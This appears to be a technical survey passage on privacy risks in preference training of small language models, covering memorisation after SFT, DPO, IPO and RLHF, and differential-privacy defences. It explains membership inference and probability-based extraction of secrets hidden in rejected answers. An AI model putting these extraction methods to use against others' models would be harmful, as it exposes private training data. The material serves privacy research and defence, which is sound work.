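Answer quality rose in all four small models, but leakage rose in the two Qwen models and fell in the two Llama models. The k-anonymity estimate barely changed, so answer quality was probably the main driver of the search. A question that keeps more of the user's details will often get a better answer, which would explain the extra leaks from the Qwen models. The Llama results show that this trade-off is avoidable, at least when a model starts out bad at both getting good answers and limiting leaks.

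Leakage rose most in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, from 35.1% to 66.5%, and that model's answers also got slightly worse. It rose in the 8-billion-parameter Llama as well, from 24.9% to 35.8%. These increases make small size a poor explanation, though Li, Yu and Hirschberg suggest that smaller Qwen models struggle to improve quality and privacy together.

These results are not direct evidence about DPO, because no weights changed. The same problem could still arise if a developer trains several DPO versions of a model and keeps the one with the best answers, because that choice is also made without considering leaks.

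## Leaks of the training data

A preference pair that teaches a model to withhold an account number usually contains the number in its rejected answer. If the number is real, the training data then includes the secret that the developer wants to protect. How easily the secret can leak from the trained model depends on the training method, because some methods expose the model to much more of a pair's text than others.

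### How a pair's text reaches the model

SFT trains the language model directly on example answers, and DPO and IPO train it directly on both answers in each preference pair. In RLHF, only the reward model trains on the pairs, so during reinforcement learning the language model can learn about the recorded answers only through the reward model's scores. The language model still receives the prompts, and it also trains on the chosen answers if the developer first used them for SFT.

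A model can still leak a secret that training has made less likely. Suppose a rejected answer contains the four-digit code 4821, and the reference model gives each of the 10,000 possible codes a probability of 0.01%. DPO lowers the probability of 4821 to 0.0001% and leaves the others roughly unchanged. The model will almost never write the code, and a search of its replies would find no leak. But an attacker who can read the model's probabilities can try all 10,000 codes and pick out the one that is a hundred times less likely than the rest.

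This trace can be clearer when both answers in a pair begin with the same words. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words, so the shared opening contributes equal terms, which cancel in DPO's gradient. If the chosen answer is "The code is confidential" and the rejected one is "The code is 4821", the gradient comes only from "confidential" and "4821". The trace weakens if the model learns to avoid codes in general, because all 10,000 then become less likely together.

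### Memorisation at each stage

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, measured how much training text a model can reproduce after each kind of training. They had a large model write 6,554 Python programs, mostly about cryptography. In 1,489 programs that open a file, they replaced the file path with one of 100 invented paths resembling personal data, such as a folder named after a Megan Collins. Each path appeared in about 15 programs. For another 3,562 programs, they tested whether the model could reproduce an ordinary line of code.

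The researchers gave the model the code around a gap, and the model filled the gap with its most likely text. They counted the result as memorised if it was within 10% of the original in edit distance (the number of single-character changes, divided by the length of the longer text) and a control model not trained on these programs did not come as close. The control matters because a competent model can predict many lines of code without having memorised them. For the same reason, the researchers left out very short lines and lines that the model could copy from the surrounding code.

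| Training on these programs | Model | Lines of code reproduced | Invented paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion) | 17.6% | 50% |
| RLHF, through the reward model | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion) | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Models trained with IPO reproduced about 20 times as many lines of code as those trained with RLHF, and Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is the safer choice for sensitive preference data. The results for the invented paths, which are closest to personal information, support this conclusion much less. Models trained with IPO reproduced almost none of these paths, although those trained with SFT reproduced half. The reason for this difference is unclear.

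Different controls, as well as different models, weaken the comparison of lines of code. For SFT and RLHF, the control was a model trained on other Python code, but for IPO it was Gemma before any of this training. Anything Gemma learned during training about the general style of these programs could therefore count as memorisation, which may inflate the IPO figures. The researchers did not test DPO, which has no target margin and so keeps widening the gap between the two responses in a pair for longer.

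RLHF did not fully undo memorisation from an earlier SFT stage. In a separate run, the model could reproduce 319 lines after SFT, about 9% of the total, and between 43% and 47% of these survived reinforcement learning. This is slightly under half, although the paper's abstract says that most memorised examples survive. Whether the model still reproduced the invented paths depended more on the KL penalty. It reproduced 54.8% of them after SFT, the same share after reinforcement learning with a strong penalty, and 12.6% with a weak one. SFT on sensitive chosen answers therefore carries a risk of memorisation, whichever method follows.

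The prompts used in reinforcement learning were a minor source of leaks. Even with a weak penalty and 70 passes through the data, the model memorised fewer than 0.5% of them.

Edit distance misses answers that repeat the content of a training example in different words. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses embedding models, which compare texts by meaning. It estimates that approximate string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the training data that could be extracted, and reports that models readily reproduce data from both SFT and reinforcement learning. Edit distance can therefore seriously understate leakage for a company that wants to keep its training examples private. This matters less for an account number, which leaks only if the digits are right.

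### Recognising a training pair

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a membership inference test for preference data, called PREMIA. It compares the trained model's probability for an answer with that of a reference model:

ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Training should raise the ratio ρ for a chosen answer and lower it for a rejected one. An attacker who has a single answer therefore looks for an unusually high or low ρ. An attacker who has both answers in a pair uses the difference ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l), and a large value suggests the pair was in the training set.

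This attack comes close to measuring the training objective, because log ρ(y_w) − log ρ(y_l) is the margin m, which DPO raises on its training pairs. It works to the extent that m rises less on pairs the model has not seen. Using the ratios instead of their logarithms can weaken the test when likelihood displacement occurs. In the earlier example of displacement, where the margin reached 33, the difference in ratios is only about 0.14, so an unseen pair with ratios of 2 and 1 would score higher. Yang and colleagues use average log-probabilities in their version of the pair test, which they apply to models trained with privacy pairs.

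Feng and colleagues trained models on two datasets. The chosen response is the answer with more votes in the Stack Exchange data, which covers programming questions, and the film review with the more positive tone in the IMDB data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for whole pairs. This is the chance that a random training pair scores higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5.

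| Model | Parameters (billions) | Stack Exchange: DPO / PPO | IMDB: DPO / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.4 | 0.91 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.8 | 0.92 / 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 3 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 7 | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.56 / 0.51 |

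The attack was hardly better than guessing after PPO, but after DPO it recognised Stack Exchange pairs very well at every model size. It also recognised single answers, and did almost as well on rejected answers (AUROC 0.73 to 0.79) as on chosen ones (0.77 to 0.86).

The IMDB results depend on how easy the preference is to learn. Mistral-7B identified the better review in more than 90% of pairs after a fifth of an epoch. A model that has learned "positive is better" fits unseen pairs as well as training pairs, so an attacker has little to tell them apart by. Votes on programming answers don't follow such a simple rule, so a model can fit them closely only by learning individual pairs. A rule such as "refuse harmful requests" looks more like the IMDB case, but the experiment did not include refusals.

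The table's comparison between DPO and PPO is uneven, because DPO ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, about nine times the rate for PPO. The same team's SFT run on Mistral-7B also trained directly on the chosen answers, but for two epochs at a sixth of DPO's learning rate, and the AUROC for those answers was only 0.53. DPO's heavier training therefore probably explains part of its exposure. But PPO reached a higher average reward than DPO on Mistral-7B, so its low exposure was not simply due to a failure to learn.

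An attacker needs the trained model's probabilities and a suitable reference model. Attackers can realistically obtain both for small models, since many developers start from a public model and release the result. The reference model does not have to be the exact model the developer started from. When Feng and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA-7B on Stack Exchange with the 3-billion-parameter version as the reference, the AUROC for pairs fell only from 0.91 to 0.88.

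### The argument that DPO overfits more

Feng and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO should be more exposed than PPO. They set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. PPO then maximises the estimated reward of answers that the model writes to the training prompts, while DPO maximises it over the recorded answers only. Three errors can make the trained model worse than the best possible model: ε_r, from estimating the reward; ε_x, from having only a sample of prompts; and ε_y, from having only a sample of answers. The table shows the upper bounds on the loss of true reward.

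| | On the training data | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2ε_r | 2ε_r + 2ε_x + 2ε_y |
| PPO | 2ε_r + 2ε_x | 2ε_r + 2ε_x |

DPO's upper bound on the loss is lower than PPO's on the training data and higher on new data, which is the pattern of overfitting. The PPO entry for the training data mistakenly gives ε_x, whereas the proof arrives at ε_y. A more serious problem is that the actual losses could lie anywhere below these bounds, and either method's could be the lower, so the bounds make greater overfitting by DPO plausible but don't prove it.

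The next step connects overfitting to membership inference. An attacker should believe that a pair was in the training data if its loss ℓ is well below some threshold. If this threshold is constant and both methods reach their best possible solution, a training pair is at least as easy to recognise after DPO as after PPO. Feng and colleagues call the constant threshold restrictive, and they also derive a bound that does without it:

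score ≥ log( 1 − (1 − 1/(nα))ⁿ ) − ℓ/T

Here n is the number of training examples, T represents the randomness of training, and a smaller α means a closer fit. They assume that the losses on different training examples are independent, although one set of parameters has to fit all the examples. They conclude from the formula that closer fits and smaller datasets carry a higher privacy risk.

The bound is too weak to support this. A score of zero corresponds to a 50% probability that the pair was in the training data, and the right-hand side can never exceed zero, so the bound never guarantees the attacker more than 50%. Dataset size also has almost no effect on it. With α = 0.5 and a loss of zero, going from ten examples to infinitely many lowers the guaranteed probability from 47.2% to 46.4%. A simpler reason to expect more risk from small datasets is that each example makes up a larger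 share of the training and developers tend to repeat it more often.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any attack can reveal about a single training record. Testing a model against known attacks can't guarantee this, since a better attack might succeed. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results, P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ. When ε and δ are small, leaving out any one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible results, so the trained model reveals little about that record. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum. A smaller ε requires more noise.

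DP-SGD makes DPO slower and less accurate. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They set ε to 16, a weak guarantee that allows probabilities to differ by a factor of almost nine million. Even so, the model ordered only 55% of the test pairs correctly (by the sign of the margin), compared with 64% for ordinary DPO, and training took six times as long.

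Their alternative, PrivDPO, protects only the label, meaning which of the two answers the rater preferred. It assumes that the attacker already knows the prompt and both answers. Swapping the two answers in a pair changes the DPO gradient in only one respect. The direction ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) keeps the same line, and its weight changes from ψ to ψ − 1, where ψ = σ(−βm). PrivDPO therefore needs to randomise only this one number. It replaces ψ with

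- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

On average, the weight is still ψ, which is 0.5 at the start of training. With ε = 1, PrivDPO then gives 73% of the pairs a weight of 1.08 and the other 27% a weight of −1.08. The negative weight trains the model towards the rejected answer. Over a large batch these errors mostly cancel. Jiang and colleagues had between 64,000 and 161,000 examples in each dataset, and the noise would average out much less in a set of 2,000 pairs.

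Seeing the trained model can multiply an attacker's odds that the rater preferred a particular answer (the label) by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts at 50%, their justified confidence can rise to at most 62% with ε = 0.5, 73% with ε = 1 and 88% with ε = 2. The guarantee covers one epoch, and the values of ε add up over further epochs, so three epochs at ε = 1 would allow 95%.

The table shows the loss in performance on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data. The middle columns show the share of test pairs that each model ordered correctly. The last column shows how often a judge model chose PrivDPO's replies over ordinary DPO's, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

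| Model | DPO | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Preferred to DPO, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% | 42.7% |

With ε = 1, Qwen and Llama lost little more than the variation between random seeds, which Jiang and colleagues estimated at about one point. With ε = 0.5, Pythia lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

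They also tested how well an attacker could guess the labels. Ordinary DPO gave the attacker an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points on training pairs, beyond what the attacker could infer without the training data or from general learning. PrivDPO with ε = 0.5 reduced this to less than one point. The ordinary DPO run lasted a single epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand times lower than in the PREMIA experiment. Some memorisation evidently happens even with such light training, though part of it may come from the SFT stage that preceded DPO.

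Label protection is valuable when people's choices between political or medical answers reveal something about them. It does little for refusal training, where anyone who reads the two answers can tell which one the developer marked as better. It also doesn't protect an account number in a rejected answer, because the number is part of the text rather than the label.

PrivDPO could even make that leak worse. SFT on only the chosen answers would reveal the preference labels, so Jiang and colleagues first train the model equally on the chosen and rejected answers. With refusal or privacy pairs, this would teach the model to write the harmful answers and reproduce the secrets, and the noisy preference stage would then have to undo that training.

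*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes a method that protects the prompts and answers as well as the labels. The private pairs are used only to train simple reward models with added noise. A language model then writes several answers to public prompts, and the reward models pick the best and worst of these as a new pair. The final model never trains on private text. With ε = 2, Pythia-2.8B trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, compared with 37.0% after training on the real pairs, presumably under the same privacy limit. This method suits a developer with confidential conversations better than hiding only the labels.

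### Do small models memorise less?

The evidence from preference training gives little reason to rely on a small model for protection against leaks, although studies of pretraining have generally found that larger models memorise more. In the experiment by Pappu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma memorised 19.5% of the lines of code and the 2-billion-parameter version 18.2%. With about 3,500 lines, the difference could be due to chance. In the PREMIA results, the smallest GPT-2 was nearly as exposed as Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange and much more exposed on IMDB. Feng and colleagues attribute the IMDB result to the larger models' better generalisation.

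Differences between model families can also matter more than size. On single Stack Exchange answers, Gemma-2-2B had an AUROC of 0.71 for chosen answers and 0.68 for rejected ones, lower than every GPT-2 model, including the one with about a twentieth as many parameters.

The pretraining result may not apply to fine-tuning, which uses far less data. In pretraining, a model is trained on far more text than it can store, so its size limits how much it retains. A secret such as a random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits of information, so a thousand of them contain about 53,000 bits. One pair of LoRA matrices of the size Menezes and colleagues used has 131,000 trainable parameters, and a model has many such pairs. Even if each parameter could store only one bit, a single pair would have room for all thousand secrets.

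Models store details more easily when the training data repeats them. The SFT model reproduced the invented file paths, each of which appeared in about 15 programs, far more often than the lines of code (50% against 17.6%). The paths and the lines also differ in other ways, so repetition may not fully explain the gap. A developer who trains on 1,500 refusals for three epochs, and copies the most useful examples several times to balance the data, could easily show the model the same secret 15 times.

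A small model may still leak less often by accident because it is less capable. For instance, it may garble a long number that a larger model would copy correctly. This offers less protection against someone who has the weights and can compare probabilities directly. The simplest precaution is to replace every real name, number and path with an invented one before building the pairs. The model can still learn from invented examples to withhold account numbers, and any trace of those examples in the weights will not expose a real account.

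## What adding privacy pairs does to harmlessness and helpfulness

A developer who wants a small model to protect secrets can add privacy pairs to its preference data. Yang and colleagues tested how this affects helpfulness and harmlessness, with a method they call Privacy-Pressure Preference Mixing. In the smaller of their two models, adding privacy pairs made the secrets less probable but slightly lowered the harmlessness score. This looks like a trade-off between privacy and safety, but it could also come from how training time was divided.

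### The experiment

Every version trained on the same 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each version also trained on 0, 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs about artificial identifiers. The 538 pairs covered 100 identifiers, of which 33 appeared once, 33 five times and 34 ten times. The 269-pair set was half of these pairs, and the 1,076-pair set contained each of them twice.

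The experiments used Gemma 3 270M with five random seeds and Gemma 2 2B, stored at 4 bits per weight, with three. Both models could already follow instructions. Each run used DPO with LoRA, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and lasted 100 steps regardless of pool size.

Helpfulness accuracy is the share of 150 held-out helpfulness pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) than the rejected one. Harmlessness accuracy is the same measure on 150 held-out harmlessness pairs. Guessing would give 0.5 on either. The canary score is the average log-probability per token of an identifier's hidden ending, so a lower score means the model is less likely to write that ending. The table shows averages and standard deviations across seeds.

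| Model | Privacy pairs | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy | Canary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0 | 0.579 ± 0.009 | 0.461 ± 0.020 | −7.95 ± 1.16 |
| 270M | 269 | 0.580 ± 0.005 | 0.441 ± 0.017 | −9.49 ± 1.16 |
| 270M | 538 | 0.580 ± 0.012 | 0.436 ± 0.008 | −9.71 ± 1.26 |
| 270M | 1,076 | 0.588 ± 0.006 | 0.427 ± 0.007 | −10.64 ± 1.16 |
| 2B | 0 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.444 ± 0.008 | −7.35 ± 1.29 |
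| 2B | 269 | 0.616 ± 0.004 | 0.431 ± 0.017 | −11.76 ± 0.08 |
| 2B | 538 | 0.609 ± 0.017 | 0.431 ± 0.008 | −12.62 ± 1.01 |
| 2B | 1,076 | 0.598 ± 0.017 | 0.489 ± 0.073 | −31.91 ± 4.87 |

In the 270M model, the largest set of privacy pairs made a typical identifier token about 15 times less likely than in the baseline, which had no privacy pairs. Harmlessness accuracy fell with each increase in privacy pairs, while helpfulness accuracy hardly changed. In the 2B model, the canary score fell much further. Harmlessness accuracy dipped and then rose, but the three runs with the most privacy pairs differed so much that the rise could easily be due to chance.

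The 270M model's fall from 0.461 to 0.427 amounts to five of the 150 test pairs. The fall is large compared with the variation between seeds, so randomness in training is unlikely to explain it. However, if every run used the same 150 test pairs, the variation between seeds does not measure how much the result depends on the choice of pairs.

### Dilution or interference

Because the number of steps was fixed, every privacy pair took the place of another pair. The number of different pairs that each 2B run sampled, between 83 and 100, suggests that the model trained on one pair per step. A run would then have included, on average:

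| Privacy pairs in the pool | Helpfulness pairs used | Harmlessness pairs used | Privacy pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 269 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 21.2 |
| 538 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| 1,076 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 51.8 |

The model given the most privacy pairs trained on about half as many harmlessness pairs as the baseline. Harmlessness accuracy may have fallen for that reason alone, in which case adding pairs about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, would have had the same effect. The other possible explanation is interference, in which training on privacy pairs itself worsens the model's answers to harmful requests.

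The helpfulness results do not rule out dilution, even though the model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs rose slightly when it trained on half as many. Dilution can only remove gains that training would otherwise have produced. If 50 helpfulness pairs produced no measurable gain, 24 would do no worse.

Yang and colleagues do not report the untrained model's accuracies, which would help to decide between the two explanations. If the untrained 270M model scored about 0.43 on harmlessness, the baseline's training raised the score to 0.46, and dilution of that gain could explain the whole decline. If it already scored 0.46, the baseline's training produced no gain to dilute, and something in the versions with privacy pairs lowered the score.

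It would be surprising if adding privacy pairs interfered with harmlessness. The chosen answers in these pairs withhold information, and if the model learned to withhold it in response to other requests too, it should refuse more harmful ones. That might not raise harmlessness accuracy, though, because the chosen answer in a harmlessness pair is not always a refusal. In the public preference data that Pant used, many chosen answers to harmful requests looked as harmful as the rejected ones.

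Harmlessness accuracy was also below 0.5 in every version, so every model, including the baseline, usually assigned the worse answer a higher probability. The measure compares the two answers' current probabilities without subtracting the reference model's, so after only 100 steps it probably still mostly reflects the probabilities the model started with. A model can score 0.43 and still refuse nearly every harmful request, because it may write neither of the two recorded answers. Yang and colleagues did not generate answers from the models, so the experiment gives no refusal rate, over-refusal rate or harmful output rate.

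### Suppressing secrets that the baseline never saw

The lower canary scores mean that privacy pairs trained the model to avoid the identifiers, which is suppression rather than reduced memorisation. The baseline had not memorised the identifiers, because its training data contained none of them. Its score of −7.95 is what the 270M model gives to strings it has not seen. Showing that privacy pairs reduce memorisation would require starting with a model that had memorised the identifiers.

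The model could learn to suppress only the listed strings or identifiers of this kind in general. The researchers tested the same 100 identifiers they used to build the pairs, with no held-out set. But a run with one pair per step would not train on all of them. Even with 1,076 privacy pairs in the pool, about 52 draws would cover only about 37 identifiers, including 3 of the 33 rarest. The canary score averages over all 100, with equal weight for the rare, medium and frequent groups.

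The 2B model's score fell by 24.6 in that condition. If only the identifiers used in training had become less likely, their scores would have had to fall by about 67 per token, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, the model learned to avoid this kind of string after this kind of prompt. The researchers could check this by splitting their existing scores by whether each run had sampled the identifier.

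A general rule would protect new secrets of the same type, but it could also make the model withhold too much. A customer who asks for their own order number should get it, but a model that has learned only to avoid identifiers might refuse. The privacy pairs never reward disclosure, and the evaluation has no cases where disclosure is right.

### Why the membership-inference score fell

For the 2B model, Yang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which pairs in the pool a run had sampled for training. They scored sampled and unsampled pairs with their per-token version of PREMIA. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a sampled pair scores higher than an unsampled one (guessing gives 0.5).

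| Privacy pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Privacy pairs alone | All pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.815 | 0.795 | – | 0.804 |
| 269 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.469 | 0.608 |
| 538 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
| 1,076 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.493 | 0.596 |

With 1,076 privacy pairs, helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were as easy to recognise as in the baseline. The overall fall in the last column is therefore misleading if read as evidence that privacy pairs made the training data much harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of pairs in the test may explain part of the fall.

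A short calculation suggests that it explains most of it. Let p be the share of privacy pairs in the test, A_p their AUROC and A_o the average AUROC of the other two kinds. Suppose that all privacy pairs, sampled or not, score higher than all other pairs, because the model has learned to withhold identifiers in general. When the test compares a privacy pair with another pair, the sampled one then scores higher only half of the time. The overall AUROC is

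p² · A_p + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² · A_o

Based on the expected number of different pairs in each run, p is about 19%, 30% and 44% in the three conditions. The formula then gives 0.61, 0.63 and 0.60, which match the reported values to two decimal places. The match is this close partly by luck, since each run had only 17 to 55 sampled pairs of each kind. Still, the match shows that an overall score near 0.6 is compatible with no protection for the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

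Those pairs had a lower AUROC with 269 and 538 privacy pairs than in the baseline, but it rose again as the number of privacy pairs increased, which is the opposite of what a protective effect would produce. With three seeds and such small tests, the dip may be due to chance.

The near-chance results for the privacy pairs are more informative. Feng and colleagues also found near-chance results on film reviews, where the preference was easy to learn, and withholding the identifier is an easy rule too. If the repeated rows for an identifier are identical, the unsampled privacy pairs concern identifiers that the run never used, so the near-chance results also support the idea that suppression was general.

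### Pairs that win on privacy and usefulness

A user who asks for an identifier would often find the revealing answer more helpful, so a privacy pair can work against helpfulness. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) says that two objectives conflict on a pair of answers when the better answer under one is the worse answer under the other. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that a higher share of conflicting pairs led to worse results on both objectives. When 90% of the pairs conflicted, one DPO-based method did little better than the SFT model it started from.

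A developer can avoid such conflicts by using only pairs in which the more private answer is at least as useful. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) did this in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, for models that rewrite online comments to hide the commenter's age, occupation, location and other personal attributes. GPT-4o rewrote artificial comments up to three times. After each version, it guessed the commenter's attributes and scored the text for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content. The researchers used these records for SFT and then for DPO. In each DPO pair, the chosen version had to reveal less than the rejected one and have an average usefulness score at least as high.

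In one example, GPT-4o can infer from the comment "Schools today champion skill over stereotype!" that the author is a teacher. Replacing "Schools" with "Institutions" does not prevent this, but replacing it with "Organizations" does. However, the "Organizations" version has a meaning score of 8, compared with 9 for "Institutions". The rule therefore excludes this pair, because it would train the model to give up meaning for privacy.

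Kim, Jeon and Shin trained Llama-3-8B, which is above the small range, in four ways. For each, the table shows the share of attributes that an attacker model guessed correctly after one rewrite, followed by the rewrite's usefulness score. The comments in the hard test reveal attributes through context instead of obvious keywords. Before any rewriting, the attacker correctly guessed 62.5% of the attributes in the main test and 84.6% in the hard test.

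| Training set-up | Main test: SFT → with DPO | Hard test: SFT → with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting only | 51.3%, 0.963 → 48.4%, 0.959 | 67.2%, 0.953 → 68.5%, 0.949 |
| Rewriting and judging rewrites | 49.8%, 0.968 → 49.3%, 0.968 | 67.9%, 0.959 → 68.2%, 0.948 |
| Same, with the attacker's guesses as feedback | 46.0%, 0.958 → 46.4%, 0.952 | 67.5%, 0.952 → 68.9%, 0.941 |
| Same, with the attacker's confidence in the privacy score | 45.8%, 0.952 → 37.9%, 0.931 | 67.1%, 0.952 → 61.4%, 0.934 |

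DPO gave a clear gain over SFT only in the last set-up. In the other three, it made both privacy and usefulness slightly worse on the hard test, although Kim, Jeon and Shin write that it consistently improved on SFT. Including the attacker's confidence probably helped because a rewrite could then count as more private if it only made the attacker less sure. This provides many more comparisons than counting only rewrites that stop the attacker from guessing correctly.

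Even in the best set-up, DPO lowered usefulness by about two points, although no chosen answer was less useful than the rejected one. This is probably because privacy improved in every pair while usefulness could stay the same, so the model learned to generalise the text but not when to stop. Kim, Jeon and Shin also used β = 0.01, which lets the model move far from the SFT version.

The text loses more of its usefulness when the model rewrites its own output repeatedly. In another example, the comment "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here" suggests that the author lives in Japan. After five rounds it had become "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places", which is too vague to be informative. After three rounds on the main test, the attacker's success had fallen to 26.3% and the usefulness score to 0.862. The 3- and 4-billion-parameter models stopped improving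 earlier than the 8-billion ones, and the 1-billion models were weaker still, though all of them beat tools that only remove names or paraphrase.

A later test with different judges found a larger loss of usefulness. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) reported that the usefulness score of the DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter anonymiser fell from 0.882 after one round to 0.679 after five. They replaced DPO with reinforcement learning and penalised any rewrite whose usefulness fell below a fixed floor. At about the same level of privacy (26% of attributes guessed), their model scored 0.815 for usefulness and the DPO model 0.791. After three rounds, their model scored 0.730 for usefulness with the floor and 0.650 without it.

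These anonymisers never have to decide whether to refuse a request, so the results do not show how privacy training affects harmlessness. The rule for choosing pairs could still carry over to an assistant. If a user asks to move a delivery and also wants a neighbour's account number, the chosen answer would move the delivery and withhold the number, and the rejected answer would move the delivery and reveal the number. In a second pair, the rejected answer could refuse the whole request, which would reduce the incentive to protect the number by not helping at all.

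### An experiment that could settle the matter

Yang and colleagues suggest a control in which privacy pairs replace some of the others, so that the pool stays the same size. This would not remove dilution, because the model would still train on fewer harmlessness pairs. To separate the explanations, the number of harmlessness pairs that the model trains on has to stay constant. One way is to use each pair exactly once, one per step:

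| Version | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Added pairs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | None | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 500 about an unrelated preference, such as writing style | 1,500 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 500 about privacy | 1,500 |
| D | 250 | 250 | 500 about privacy | 1,000 |

If C does worse on harmlessness than B, the content of the privacy pairs is the cause. If B and C do equally well but D does worse, dilution is the better explanation. The comparison should also include the untrained model, to show how much there was to gain or lose.

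The privacy test needs identifiers that no version has trained on, including some in unfamiliar formats, and users who are and are not entitled to the information. To test memorisation, the researchers would first train all versions on a set of secrets through SFT. They would then measure whether privacy pairs make those secrets harder to extract, both by asking for them and by reading the model's probabilities.

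The models should also write responses to harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and requests involving confidential information. Refusals, harmful answers, evasive answers, leaks and needless withholding should be counted separately. If a rate is near 50%, reliably detecting a change of 3.4 points, the size of the fall in the 270M model, takes more than 3,000 prompts per version. Fewer are needed if every version answers the same prompts. A fifth version could use privacy pairs whose chosen answers also complete the user's task. If C became less helpful and this version did not, developers could avoid the loss by building their privacy pairs differently.

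## How to compare trained models on several rates at once

A developer who has trained several versions of a model has to choose one, and usually no version is best on every rate. One version is clearly better than another only if none of its rates is worse and at least one is better. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and the versions that no other version dominates form the Pareto frontier. The developer can discard the rest without deciding how bad each kind of error is, but to choose between versions on the frontier, they have to weight the errors against each other.

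Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, tested 24 models on newly generated prompts. Three small models had these error rates:

| | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 6.2% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Over-refusal | 3.7% | 0.4% | 21.3% |
| Disclosure leaks | 70.2% | 76.1% | 93.4% |

Each model is best on one rate, so none beats another on every rate. The leak rate is itself an average over six tasks, so it depends on how those tasks are weighted. On prompts written as database queries, Gemma-3-1B leaked 38.4% of the time and Gemma-3-4B 84.9%. On requests to remove the personal details from a document, Gemma-3-1B leaked more often (91.5% against 46.5%). The leak rates are high partly because the definition of a leak is strict. One task asks the model to rewrite a patient record in its own words, and any personal detail it repeats counts as a leak, even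 though the user supplied the record.

Averaging different tests into one safety score can hide even more. Deniz and colleagues examined a leaderboard whose safety score combines seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their replies contain harmful language. The average of the seven refusal tests ranked the models similarly to the new prompts (rank correlation 0.67), but including the other two tests reduced the correlation to −0.02.

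### Weighing the errors

The expected cost of a model's errors is the sum, over every kind of error, of

number of requests of that kind × error rate × cost of one error

Suppose that two versions of a model have these rates:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 5% | 3% |
| Over-refusal of harmless requests that look harmful | 6% | 18% |
| Disclosure leaks | 20% | 5% |

In every 10,000 requests, a public chatbot might receive 100 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones that look harmful, and 20 attempts to extract its system prompt. An assistant holding a law firm's client records might receive, per 10,000, 10 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones that look harmful, and 200 for client records the user is not entitled to see. We can assign a penalty of 1 to each needless refusal, 20 to each harmful answer, 5 to each leaked system prompt and 50 to each leaked client record.

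| Cost per 10,000 requests | Chatbot, A | Chatbot, B | Records, A | Records, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Needless refusals | 60 | 180 | 12 | 36 |
| Leaks | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total | 180 | 245 | 2,022 | 542 |

Version A is the better chatbot and version B the better records assistant, although their error rates are the same in both settings.

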